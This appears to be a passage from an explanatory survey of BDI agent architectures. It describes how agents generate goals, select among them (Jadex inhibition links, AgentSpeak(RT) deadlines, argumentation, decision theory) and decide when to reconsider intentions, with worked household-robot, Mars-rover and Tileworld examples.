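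This drawback is partly justified because an agent that builds a complete extension for each choice can account for obligations that the choice itself creates. Broersen and colleagues discuss a case in which Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but cannot do both. A norm also requires him to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. An agent that compared only the two tasks would overlook this duty, because it arises only once Al decides against Bob's task. The oversight could matter even if Bob's task is trivial, since failing to tell him would make Al look unreliable.

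A further component then selects one extension, and tries another if the planner cannot find a feasible plan for the first. Broersen and colleagues list several selection methods, including random choice, and say that all have drawbacks. They built a BOID prototype in Prolog and tried it on small examples like these. The examples show that the priorities produce the intended behaviour, but not how well the method copes with a large set of rules. *Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) later presented an abstract programming language for agents that can generate sets of goals, select goals, and generate and execute plans.

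### Rules that start from a purpose

Jan Broersen, one of BOID's designers, later helped to revise it. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) argue that default rules suit reactive behaviour, in which an observed fact triggers an action. They think desires and obligations require reasoning that starts from a state the agent wants or ought to bring about. BOID's original rules allow both observed facts and anticipated states as conditions, without distinguishing between them.

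They illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher John Horty. An agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. It cannot both keep the appointment and help the child. The original BOID would have two obligation rules:

```
promise         ->  meet
drowning_child  ->  help
```

If the designer gives the second rule a higher priority, the agent correctly helps the child. Helping matters more because it would save a life, while meeting the friend would only keep a promise. But the rules don't record this reason, and the facts that the agent made a promise and that a child is drowning don't explain the priority on their own.

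The revised architecture, BOID*, represents such purposes using abduction, which is reasoning backwards from a result to something that would explain it. For instance, someone who knows that birds normally fly and sees an animal flying may guess that it is a bird. In BOID*, the agent reasons backwards from something it wants or ought to achieve to an action. The obligations become "in order not to break promises, meet the friend" and "in order to save a life, help the child".

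BOID* handles the example in two stages. The first stage uses only beliefs and earlier intentions. The agent already intends to meet its friend if it has promised to, so this stage produces the goal of going to lunch.

In the second stage, the agent builds chains of rules that start from its purposes. One chain leads from not breaking promises to meeting the friend, and then to the condition that there is a promise. The other leads from saving a life to helping the child, and then to the condition that a child is drowning. The designer has ranked saving a life above keeping promises, so the agent keeps only the chain that leads to helping. It adds an intention to help if a child is drowning and reduces the priority of the lunch intention to zero. The next time it generates goals, it should help the child instead of going to lunch.

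BOID* also corrects a mistake that arises when default rules express preconditions. In an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason, an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if it is available. Written as a default rule, this belief becomes "if I have decaf, decaf is available". The desire adds "have decaf" to E, which makes the belief rule applicable, so the agent concludes that decaf is available merely because it wants some.

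Putting beliefs before desires does not prevent this, because the agent had no belief about availability that could block the desire. The belief rules in the conference example have the same form but cause no trouble, because they predict what would follow from a choice of room. The decaf rule instead states what must already be true for the agent to get its coffee.

In BOID*, the agent reasons that it can have decaf only if decaf is available, and it forms an intention to have decaf if there is any. It does not act on this intention until it has reason to believe that there is some. If it believes that there is none, it forms an intention not to have decaf. Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on BOID had already dealt with this kind of wishful thinking in another way.

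With BOID*, the designer still has to rank the purposes, for example by stating that saving a life comes before keeping a promise, and the architecture does not explain why. However, one such ranking can cover many rules that serve the same two purposes, so the designer does not have to rank every pair of rules. The chains also link each new intention to its purpose, which the robot's AgentSpeak battery rule did not do.

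A fixed ranking of purposes can be too simple, because some promises matter more than others. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace the priorities with further rules about which attitudes take precedence in which situations. They support their proposal with definitions and worked examples but do not report an implementation.

### Goals from drives

A different approach derives goals from quantities that rise and fall as the agent acts. Norman and Long (1994) described an agent directed by motives instead of fixed top-level goals. The agent creates goals in reaction to a situation and in anticipation of one.

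Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a robot that behaves like a Mars rover and generates goals from motivations. Each motivation has a name, a value and an importance. The value measures the motivation's current strength and changes with the robot's state. When the value crosses a threshold, the robot generates a goal. The importance depends on the situation and is meant to resolve conflicts, for example when the robot needs to recharge but is close to something interesting.

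| Motivation | What the robot monitors | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge, initially 100 units | Below 40 | Recharge |
| Acquire data | Time since the last panoramic image | Above 100 | Take a panoramic image |
| Communicate image data | Free storage, initially 30 units | Below 10 | Send the images to the lander |
| Relocalise | Distance since it last checked its position | Above 60 | Check its position |

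In Coddington's example, scientists ask the rover for pictures of two objects. It makes four drives, calibrates its camera and photographs the first object. These steps take 116 units of time, which is over the threshold of 100, so the rover generates the goal of taking a panoramic image. The planner puts this goal at the start of the remaining plan, and the clock returns to zero once the rover has taken the image. The rover then recalibrates its camera and makes two more drives. Its charge falls to 30, and it generates the goal of recharging.

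The rover adopted the goals of taking a panoramic image and recharging without a request from the scientists, so it can keep doing useful work when it is out of contact with Earth. The household robot could have a similar motivation for tidiness that grows as clutter accumulates. It would then ignore a single newspaper but start tidying once there were enough of them.

The AgentSpeak battery rule also used a threshold, but MADbot explicitly records each motivation and its current strength. The robot can use this record for more than triggering a goal. For example, Coddington suggests lowering the thresholds when the robot has little to do, so that it generates more goals, and raising them when it is busy.

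A threshold can give the rover too little warning. The planner in this version has no information about battery consumption, so it may produce a plan that the rover lacks the charge to complete. The planner also often puts a new goal, such as recharging, at the end of the current plan, and the rover may run out of power before it gets there. Coddington suggests setting more cautious thresholds or making the planner deal with such goals as soon as possible.

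In a second version, Coddington gives the planner the thresholds as limits that no action may cross. The planner predicts how much charge each drive will use and inserts a visit to the charger before the battery gets too low. She tried three planners on the rover's problem. One stopped without finding a plan, and another ran out of time after 30 minutes. The third, SGPlan, produced a plan that stayed within all the limits but contained redundant actions. When she removed one of the two charging points, SGPlan also failed unless each recharge supplied more power.

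The second version also makes the rover less autonomous, because its goals come only from outside and it has nothing to do when nobody gives it one. Coddington therefore proposes a hybrid. The planner would treat battery charge and position as limits, since the rover cannot function without power or without knowing where it is. Taking panoramic images and transmitting data would remain motivations, because delaying them does less harm.

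Unlike BOID, MADbot does not check whether the goals it generates are compatible. Its design includes a component for choosing among them, but Coddington left the method for future work. Norman and Long point out in *Alarms* that an agent that creates its own goals may generate many, only a few of which are relevant at any one time. They propose a heuristic mechanism, called alarms, to control which goals the agent spends time reasoning about.

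## How does an agent select which goals to pursue?

BOID selects among goals while it is still generating them, but many other designs first collect the candidates and then select among them.

An agent can check whether a candidate goal is already achieved, whether it is possible, whether it is compatible with what the agent already intends, and whether it is worth more than competing goals. These four tests are much like those in PRACTIONIST.

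### From desire to intention

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, describe such tests in terms of beliefs. They argue that a goal needs the support of the agent's beliefs at every stage, and they distinguish four stages:

| Stage | What the goal needs |
|---|---|
| Active goal, or desire | A belief that triggers the goal or meets a condition attached to it |
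| Pursuable goal | No belief that the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself or is impossible |
| Chosen goal | No belief that the goal costs too much, and no incompatible goal that the agent prefers as more valuable or more urgent |
| Executive goal | No belief that the agent lacks the ability or that outside conditions are missing |

Goals can be incompatible in three ways. They may contradict each other, like having a window open and having it shut. They may compete for a resource, as two errands do when a robot has only one gripper. Or one may make the other unnecessary, as when someone could either borrow or buy a book.

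After the first stage, a goal mostly advances because the agent has no belief that would block it. A household robot that has never considered whether the medicine is in a locked cupboard will treat the medicine as obtainable. The robot therefore doesn't have to prove that each goal is feasible, but an agent that knows less lets more goals advance.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open whether the order of the stages is fixed, since an agent might plan before it chooses a goal. The cost test is a good reason to think it might, because the cost of a goal usually depends on the plan. They also disagree with Bratman about what an intention is. On their account, someone intends an outcome if they have chosen both the outcome and an action, and believe that the action is a means to the outcome. Intentions are then made of goals and beliefs, but they are still real mental states with their own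 role.

### The goal life cycle

A goal that an agent passes over for a competing one may be worth pursuing later, so the agent needs a way to keep the goal without acting on it. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) sets out the states a goal can be in and the operations that move it between them.

A new goal starts as pending, meaning that the agent is considering it but not acting on it. When the agent activates a goal of achieving something, it looks for a plan. The agent can suspend a goal and later resume work on it or return it to pending. If the agent drops a goal, it immediately discards the goal and any plans for it. If it aborts a goal, it cleans up first. For example, a Mars rover might tell mission control that it is abandoning an experiment.

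A maintenance goal has an extra state, monitoring, in which the agent only watches a condition. In an example from Harland and colleagues, a rover has to keep its battery at 10 per cent or above. If the charge falls below that level, the rover adopts the goal of charging to at least 30 per cent. If it predicts that the charge will fall below 10 per cent, it adopts the goal of charging to at least 60 per cent.

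Jadex, a platform for programming BDI agents in Java, uses slightly different terms. It calls a goal an option if the agent has adopted it but is not pursuing it, for instance because it conflicts with an active goal. A Jadex goal is suspended while the agent's beliefs make it invalid. For example, a goal to patrol at night is suspended while the agent believes it is daytime.

A life cycle does not determine which goals should be active. Harland and colleagues deliberately leave out the agent's reasons for activating or suspending a goal. In their model, a decision to suspend goal g appears as a new belief, suspend(g), and the rules determine the consequences, such as suspending g's subgoals. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, by Leask, Alechina and Logan, presents a later model, GROVE, which treats the decision as a choice among possible future executions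 of the agent's plans.

### Inhibition links in Jadex

Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf, in *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, propose a selection method for Jadex called Easy Deliberation. The designer declares which goals inhibit which others and how many goals of each type may be active at once. The agent activates an option if both of these conditions hold:

1. No active goal inhibits it.
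2. The number of active goals of the same type is below the limit, not counting any that the option itself inhibits.

The agent then turns every active goal that the new goal inhibits back into an option. When an active goal ends or is suspended, the agent checks whether it can now activate any options of the same type, or any that this goal was inhibiting.

Pokahr and colleagues illustrate the method with a cleaning robot. By day it looks for waste and takes each piece to a bin, at night it patrols, and it has to recharge when its battery is low. Charging inhibits all the other goals, and cleaning up a piece of waste inhibits looking for more. Cleaning up a nearer piece inhibits cleaning up one farther away, and only one cleaning goal may be active at a time.

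Suppose the robot comes across a can and a sheet of paper during the day:

| Event | Decision | Active goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The day begins | Nothing inhibits looking for waste | Look for waste |
| The robot sees the can, 6 metres away | Cleaning up the can inhibits looking | Clean up the can |
| It sees the paper, 2 metres away | The paper is nearer, so it inhibits the can, and the can does not count towards the limit | Clean up the paper |
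| The battery runs low | Charging inhibits cleaning | Charge |
| The battery is full, and the robot is now 1 metre from the can and 5 from the paper | The can inhibits the paper | Clean up the can |
| The can is in the bin | No active goal inhibits the paper | Clean up the paper |

The limit of one still matters, because two pieces of waste at exactly the same distance would not inhibit each other.

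The inhibition links must not form a loop, or the agent could go on deliberating forever. A designer can still give the household robot different priorities at different battery levels by defining two charging goals, a routine one for when the battery is below 20 per cent and an urgent one for when it is below 8 per cent. Delivering medicine would inhibit the routine goal, and the urgent goal would inhibit delivering medicine.

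The agent deliberates only when a goal becomes an option or stops being active. This can happen at any time, so deliberation does not fit easily into a loop with fixed steps. *A BDI Architecture for Goal Deliberation* (Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf, 2005) therefore breaks Rao and Georgeff's loop into separate operations, which the interpreter puts on an agenda and carries out as needed.

Pokahr and colleagues also measured how long deliberation takes. In an artificial test where every goal had links to every other, the time grew with the square of the number of goals. With more than 100 goals, the agent spent 90 per cent of its time deliberating, but the total was under 100 milliseconds even with 500 goals. The agent had no real work to do in this test, which inflates the percentage. When the cleaning robot started with 100 pieces of waste, deliberation took at most 14 per cent of the running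 time. They caution that this result may not carry over to other applications.

The method is fast partly because it considers goals only in pairs, which means a designer cannot specify that two goals together matter more than a third. The agent also does not consider plans when selecting goals, so it will not detect that the plans for two active goals need the same gripper unless the designer has added a link between those goals.

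### Priorities and deadlines

Easy Deliberation has no built-in way to tell whether there is enough time for a goal. *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) addresses this with AgentSpeak(RT), an extension of AgentSpeak for real-time agents. A new goal or belief can have a priority and a deadline, after which responding to it has no value.

On every cycle, the agent chooses one applicable plan for each new event. It then considers all its intentions, old and new, from highest to lowest priority. It adds each one to the schedule if every intention in the schedule would still meet its deadline, and otherwise drops it. Finally, it sorts the schedule by deadline and works on the intention with the earliest deadline.

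To check the deadlines, the agent needs to know how long each plan will take. The designer supplies a profile for each plan that gives the probability of finishing within a given time, and sets a confidence level α. Let et(j, α) be the time that intention j needs for a probability α of success, and let ex(j) be the time already spent on it. With the intentions in order of deadline, the schedule is feasible if, for every intention i,

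Σ(j ≤ i) [et(j, α) − ex(j)] ≤ time left until i's deadline

In their example, an agent bids in auctions for its clients and for itself, with α = 0.9. At time 1000, it has three possible bids:

| Bid | Priority | Deadline | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For client 1 | 20 | 1100 | 20 |
| For client 2 | 15 | 1010 | 20 |
| For itself | 10 | 1060 | 50 |

The agent adds client 1's bid to its schedule first because it has the highest priority. It drops client 2's bid, which needs 20 units of time but has only 10. The agent's own bid fits, and it starts work on that bid before client 1's because the deadline is earlier. It expects to finish its own bid at 1050 and client 1's by 1070.

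At 1030, client 2 asks for another bid, which has priority 15, takes 20 units of time and is due at 1065. The agent still needs 20 units to finish its own bid. If it finished its own bid first, it would complete the new one at 1070, 5 units late. If it did the new bid first, its own would be 10 units late. (The paper's figure of 20 does not fit its other figures.) The new bid has the higher priority, so the agent drops its own, despite having already spent 30 units on it.

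Vikhorev and colleagues prove that the resulting set of intentions is "priority-maximal", which means that the agent cannot add another intention to it, and any feasible intention it left out clashes with others of equal or higher priority. Such a set may not get the most value from the available time, because one goal with priority 20 can displace five with priority 19 if it takes up all the time they need. The agent also commits to a plan for each goal before checking the schedule, so it may drop a goal because the plan it chose is slow, even if the library contains a quicker one.

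The main advantage of AgentSpeak(RT) is predictability. In ordinary AgentSpeak, an agent could ignore its battery indefinitely if its event function always put the owner's requests first and requests kept arriving. An AgentSpeak(RT) agent considers every event, and under certain assumptions, such as a limit on the number of possible beliefs and goals, it responds to each one within a fixed time.

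The agent completes a scheduled intention on time with probability α if nothing more important comes up. The overall probability of completing an intention is F × (1 − U) × α, where F is the probability that it fits into the schedule and U is the probability that more important intentions later displace it. A designer can estimate F and U from how often events of each priority arrive and how long they take. If the overall probability is too low, she can write faster plans or reduce the number of high-priority events.

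### Arguments for and against a goal

A priority does not record why a goal matters, so the agent cannot tell when the reason no longer holds. An agent that selects goals by argumentation represents its reasons as arguments that can attack one another. It accepts an argument if it can defend the argument against every attack.

Rahwan and Amgoud (2007), in *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning*, use three connected systems of arguments, which concern what to believe, what to desire and which plans to adopt. Suppose the household robot has these arguments about the living room:

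- **A:** There are newspapers on the floor, so the room needs tidying.
- **B:** The owner is in the living room reading the newspapers, so they should stay where they are.
- **C:** The owner has just called from the bedroom, so she is not in the living room.

B attacks A. B and C attack each other because the owner cannot be in both rooms. The robot saw her reading an hour ago but heard her call a moment ago, so it is more certain of C. It therefore accepts C and rejects B. This leaves A without a successful attacker, so the desire to tidy the room is justified. Without C, the robot would have accepted B and left the newspapers alone.

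A justified desire still needs a plan. The robot's plans for tidying and for delivering the medicine conflict if both need the gripper now, so the robot cannot accept both. Rahwan and Amgoud compare arguments using ideas from decision theory, such as utility, so the robot can consider how much each desire is worth.

Amgoud, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex (2008), in *A constrained argumentation system for practical reasoning*, call a desire feasible if the agent has a plan for it. The agent's intentions are a consistent set of desires that are both justified and feasible. Their system computes the intentions in a single step, which prevents the agent from choosing a desire with no plan over one that has a plan. This could happen if the agent settled on its desires before looking at plans.

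### Choosing by payoff

The methods described so far do little to handle uncertain outcomes. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), written in the early 1990s, uses decision theory to compare courses of action whose results depend on chance.

Their example is Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who is sure to keep his seat if he runs again. He could run for the Senate instead, and could first commission a poll on whether voters approve of the switch. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping his House seat at 200 and losing the Senate race at 100.

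Rao and Georgeff represent Phil's beliefs as four possible worlds, one for each combination of poll result and Senate result. Each world is a tree that branches wherever Phil has a choice. He believes he could retire but doesn't have that as a goal, so the trees for his goals leave out that branch. Deliberation removes more branches, and the remaining ones are his intentions.

The decision rule determines which branches remain. Under maximin, Phil chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 100 if he runs for the Senate and 200 if he runs for the House, so he intends to run for the House whatever a poll might show.

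If he maximises expected value instead, his choice depends on the probability p of winning the Senate race. Running for the Senate is then worth 300p + 100(1 − p), which is more than 200 when p is above one half. In the example, only a favourable poll raises p above this level. Phil therefore intends to commission the poll, run for the Senate if most voters approve and run for the House if they don't. This is a conditional intention, which commits him to a course of action before he knows which seat he will run for.

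Phil compares whole courses of action, as in Rao and Georgeff's practical loop, rather than selecting a goal and then looking for a plan. His earlier intentions still restrict the comparison. If he already intended to run for the Senate, his tree would have no branch for the House. This helps keep the problem small, but each additional two-way uncertainty can double the number of worlds.

### What the designer has to supply

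| Method | Information about goals | Information about plans |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Deliberation | Inhibition links, and limits on active goals of each type | None |
| AgentSpeak(RT) | Priorities and deadlines | Time profiles for plans and actions, and a confidence level |
| Argumentation | Rules that generate desires, and the strength of the reasons for them | Rules that link actions to desires |
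| Decision theory | A payoff for each outcome, and a decision rule | A tree of actions and chance events, with probabilities |

Pokahr and colleagues chose inhibition links over utilities so that designers would not have to rank all the goals against one another. A designer who adds a plant-watering goal to the household robot only has to decide which existing goals it conflicts with. In AgentSpeak(RT), she would need a priority that makes sense next to all the others and an estimate of how long watering takes. With decision theory, she would also need the probability that the plants will die if the robot waits until tomorrow.

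## How long should an agent keep a goal it has selected?

An agent's commitment to its goals determines how often it returns to goal selection. The household robot would have no commitments if it selected its goals afresh on every cycle, but if it selected them only once, it might still be looking for the medicine after its owner had left for hospital. Bratman's argument for stable intentions implies that an agent should select goals less often than once a cycle, but he doesn't give a rate.

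Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), make this decision a separate step in a loop much like Wooldridge's. After updating its beliefs, the agent calls a function reconsider(B, I). If it returns true, the agent runs the options function and the filter again, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer suits its intentions. If it returns false, the agent goes straight to the next step of its current plan. The function should return true only when deliberating would change the agent's intentions. It must also take much less computation than deliberating, so it will sometimes be wrong, like IRMA's filter override.

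A designer therefore has to settle which discoveries justify dropping a goal, and how often the agent should stop to look for them.

### Grounds for dropping a goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque aim to specify when an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has φ as a persistent goal if it wants φ to become true at some point, believes φ is not true now, and will keep the goal until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be.

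They define intention in terms of persistent goals. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done it while believing that it was about to do it. So a robot that accidentally knocks the newspapers into the basket has not carried out an intention to put them there.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent with such goals fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativised commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes that another specified condition holds, for example that the owner no longer wants her medicine.

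In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, intentions are separate from beliefs and goals, so they can define commitment directly as a rule about how long an intention lasts. As in the example of Phil, they represent the future as a tree of choices. The formula "optional ◇φ" means that φ eventually comes true on at least one branch. Their three strategies differ in what ends an intention to bring about φ:

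| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes φ is true | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | It believes φ is true, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | It believes φ is true, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Suppose the household robot finds that the medicine bottle is empty and there is no other in the house. A blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver the medicine, and a single-minded one gives up. Suppose instead that the bottle is full, but the owner calls out that she feels better and doesn't want the medicine. A single-minded robot brings it anyway, because she still doesn't have it and the robot can still deliver it. An open-minded robot drops the errand, provided her call removes the goal. It would also give up when the bottle is empty, because Rao and Georgeff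 require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable.

In this logic, unlike in ordinary English, "p until q" can be true even if q never happens, as long as p stays true forever. A blind robot that searches for the medicine forever therefore satisfies the definition, and so does a single-minded robot that wrongly keeps believing there is another bottle somewhere.

An agent is committed only to what it intends, not to the side effects it expects. In Rao and Georgeff's example, an agent intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always come with pain, but it does not intend the pain. If the filling turns out to be painless, the agent has still achieved its goal.

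These definitions make dropping a goal depend on what the agent believes, but they don't specify how much time a program should spend checking whether its beliefs still support its goals. They also don't let a single-minded agent give up an achievable goal for a better one. An open-minded agent can, but only if another part of its design has already changed its goals.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

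*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a test bed for such questions. A simulated robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. The experimenter can also change how the robot decides when to reason and when to act. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy would depend largely on the environment.

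Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied commitment using a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation. In this work, a bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders anything, and a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bratman and colleagues had used the same words for an agent's response to a single option. Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment could be effective, and that an agent's performance also depended on how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to have their intended effects.

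Pollack then ran a larger experiment in an extended Tileworld. In the original, the robot's only top-level goal was to fill holes, and each hole earned the same score however the robot filled it. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* points out that this left the robot very little to deliberate about. The new robot also had to keep itself fuelled and build stockpiles of tiles. It scored more for a tile that matched the shape of the hole, and it could carry several tiles at once, although this burnt fuel faster.

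She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the robot takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed robot seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it perceived. She measured effectiveness as the robot's normalised score.

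More committed robots tended to be more effective, but only up to a point, beyond which extra commitment brought no further gain. Pollack describes the difference between the two extremes as "not enormous". The t values below measure how clearly it stands out from the variation between trials:

| Rate of change | t | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | p < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
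| 10 | 5.73 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | p < 0.25 |

Scores varied widely in the slowest world because the robot sometimes had the chance to complete every task. In the fastest world, both robots did so badly that their scores differed little.

The advantage followed the same curve, rising and then falling as the rate of change increased, but never becoming negative. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects that both grow as the world changes faster. The robot has more options to think about and less time to respond to them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

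### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

In these experiments, the designer fixed the degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to set it while running. They borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action the agent could take. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the cost of the time it takes:

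value of deliberating = estimated benefit − time cost

The agent deliberates if this is positive and otherwise acts.

Their version of the Tileworld has no tiles. The agent earns points by visiting holes, which appear and disappear, and when it deliberates it always chooses the nearest one. The reconsider function needs an estimate of whether a nearer hole has turned up, so it divides the average distance to a point on the grid by the number of holes likely to have appeared since the agent last deliberated. The agent keeps going if

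distance to its chosen hole < average distance ÷ estimated new holes

and otherwise deliberates. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and the chosen hole is 6 steps away. If one new hole has probably appeared, the estimate is 10 and the agent keeps going. With two, it falls to 5, and the agent stops to reconsider. The agent doesn't know when or where holes appear, only how often.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one that never replanned during a plan and a cautious one that replanned before every action. The grid was 20 squares across, and every hole was worth 10 points. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and set planning time at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, with 25 trials. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.

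When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change passed about 28, after which the cautious agent did better. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most because it planned so often. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one, although it made far fewer moves.

The adaptive agent's advantage over a fixed policy was thus clearest when planning took no time. Oddly, the adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as they took longer to make. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while the agent is planning. That is a reason to expect plans to be out of date, but replanning also takes longer, and the rule they used in the Tileworld has no term for this time. The result may therefore reflect the rule more than how an agent ought to behave.

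Pollack's committed robot never did significantly worse than the uncommitted one, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent fell behind in fast-changing worlds. The results probably differ because reasoning always took time for Pollack's robots. The two experiments also measured the rate of change on different scales, so 20 in one and 28 in the other are not comparable.

### What a grid can show

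Pollack acknowledges that the Tileworld is highly artificial, and says that its designers gave up realism, at least in the short run, for control. Control let them change one thing at a time and find an advantage that rose and then fell, which a few trials with a real robot could easily have missed. She expects the same two disadvantages to trade off against each other in other domains, with the advantage peaking at a different point.

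The results from the grid therefore support the claim that the best degree of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long thinking takes, but they don't show how often a household robot should reconsider. Schut and Wooldridge's agent knew how often holes appeared, and this rate stayed constant during a run. The agent could also see the whole grid, and its actions always worked. Nobody can tell a household robot how often its owner will change her mind, and it lacks the agent's other advantages too.

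A more basic limitation is that all the holes in that experiment were worth the same. The agent never had to choose between goals of different kinds, like medicine and charging, so its deliberation amounted to finding the nearest target. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues moved towards more realistic settings by combining a BDI deliberator with a navigation system for mobile robots. They illustrate the combination with Milou, a robot that works in a food factory, but an illustration cannot establish how often Milou should reconsider its intentions.

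### Dropping a plan without dropping the goal

When an agent in Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld changes its mind, it usually picks a new hole and a new route together. In most tasks, choosing a goal and choosing a plan are separate decisions, and an agent can drop its plan while keeping its goal.

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), give the example of an agent that wants to quench her thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. She finds that the shop has bottled water but no soda. An AgentSpeak agent may then drop the whole intention, including the goal of quenching thirst, because it cannot take the next step. An agent written in CANPLAN, an earlier language that Sardina helped to develop, may make the opposite mistake and wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda, because it keeps a goal until the goal succeeds or a special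 failure condition becomes true.

Their language, CANPLAN2, is meant to produce the sensible response. The programmer writes a declarative goal as Goal(φs, !e, φf), where φs is the condition for success, !e is the event that calls up plans for the goal, and φf is the condition for giving up. At the end of every cycle, the agent drops any goal whose success or failure condition it believes to be true. If neither is true but the current plan is stuck, it proceeds as follows:

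1. It looks for another way to buy soda, perhaps from a machine outside.
2. If there is none, it looks one level up, for another way to quench its thirst.
3. If it can buy water, it drops the soda subgoal and buys water.
4. If it can't do that either, it keeps the soda subgoal and waits.

Sardina and Padgham call this strategy flexible single-minded commitment. The agent is single-minded about quenching its thirst, but it pursues the soda only while it has no better way to do that. It tries alternatives at the lowest level first, which preserves as much as possible of what it has already done. Waiting in the fourth step makes sense because the obstacle may be temporary and dropping the plan would gain nothing.

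The agent can still persist for too long. It assumes that an applicable plan is likely to work, so if soda machines keep taking its money without giving it a soda, it will never switch to water as long as there is another machine to try. It also gives up on a goal as impossible only if the programmer foresaw the obstacle and wrote it into φf. Sardina and Padgham describe their definition as a practical approximation of single-mindedness, which seems fair. The agent also looks for alternatives only when it is stuck, so it buys soda from a shop even if the water there is half the price.

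### Comparing possible futures

An agent could look beyond its current obstacle and consider which of its possible futures it would now prefer. Leask's *GROVE* develops this idea into a model of intention revision, which means adding, dropping or altering intentions. GROVE places more constraints on how an agent may carry out its plans than Harland and colleagues' goal life cycle does.

The model starts from goal-plan trees. In such a tree, each goal branches into the alternative plans for it, and each plan branches into its subgoals. A GROVE agent chooses its intentions in four steps:

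1. It derives from each tree the sequences of steps that could achieve the goal.
2. It combines sequences for different goals into interleavings, each of which is one possible future in which the agent works on several goals.
3. It discards the interleavings that it could not execute.
4. It ranks the rest by preference and commits itself to one that it prefers most.

In Leask's example, a Mars rover is on its way to collect several rocks when it notices another interesting one. It has to work out whether it can reach the new rock and whether its container has room for all of them. If there isn't enough room, it compares futures in which it leaves out different rocks, taking into account the progress it has already made. It may rationally abandon a rock it has driven most of the way towards if an incompatible alternative is preferable overall.

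The new rock later turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, so the rover drops the intention to collect it. At the collection bin, the rover's wheels slip and one rock falls in by accident. The rover should drop the intention to deposit that rock, because it has achieved the goal without following the plan. Another rock falls on the ground. The original plan is now impossible, but the goal is still achievable, so the rover should pick up the rock and try again.

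A single-minded agent with good failure handling could deal with the boulder and both fallen rocks. It would have more trouble choosing which rocks to carry, because the rover can carry any one of them and the conflict appears only when it considers them together.

GROVE's obvious drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in more than five trillion, before the agent discards any of them or considers alternative plans. An agent that examined them all every time its beliefs changed would face the problem that led Bratman to intentions. Leask therefore also presents a bounded version, in which the agent examines only a sample of the possible futures, and states conditions under which it still commits to a rational one. A designer who uses this version has to decide how many futures the agent has time to examine and,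 as with Phil's payoffs, supply preferences over whole courses of action.

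## How does an agent select a plan for a goal?

GROVE compares whole futures, but most BDI agents choose one plan at a time, when they start work on a goal. Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015), in *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems*, give the example of a program that books holidays. Its goal-plan tree looks like this:

```
holiday                            GOAL
└─ Holiday plan
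   ├─ accommodation                GOAL
   │  ├─ Backpacker plan           $100
   │  └─ Hotel plan
   │     └─ book hotel             GOAL
   │        ├─ Three-star plan     $200
   │        └─ Five-star plan      $400
   └─ transport                    GOAL
      ├─ Train plan                $115
      └─ Flight plan
         └─ book flight            GOAL
            ├─ Jetstar plan        $90
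            └─ Qantas plan         $150
```

A goal is achieved if any one of the plans beneath it succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals are achieved. There are three ways to arrange accommodation and three to arrange transport, so the tree contains nine possible holidays.

### Relevant and applicable plans

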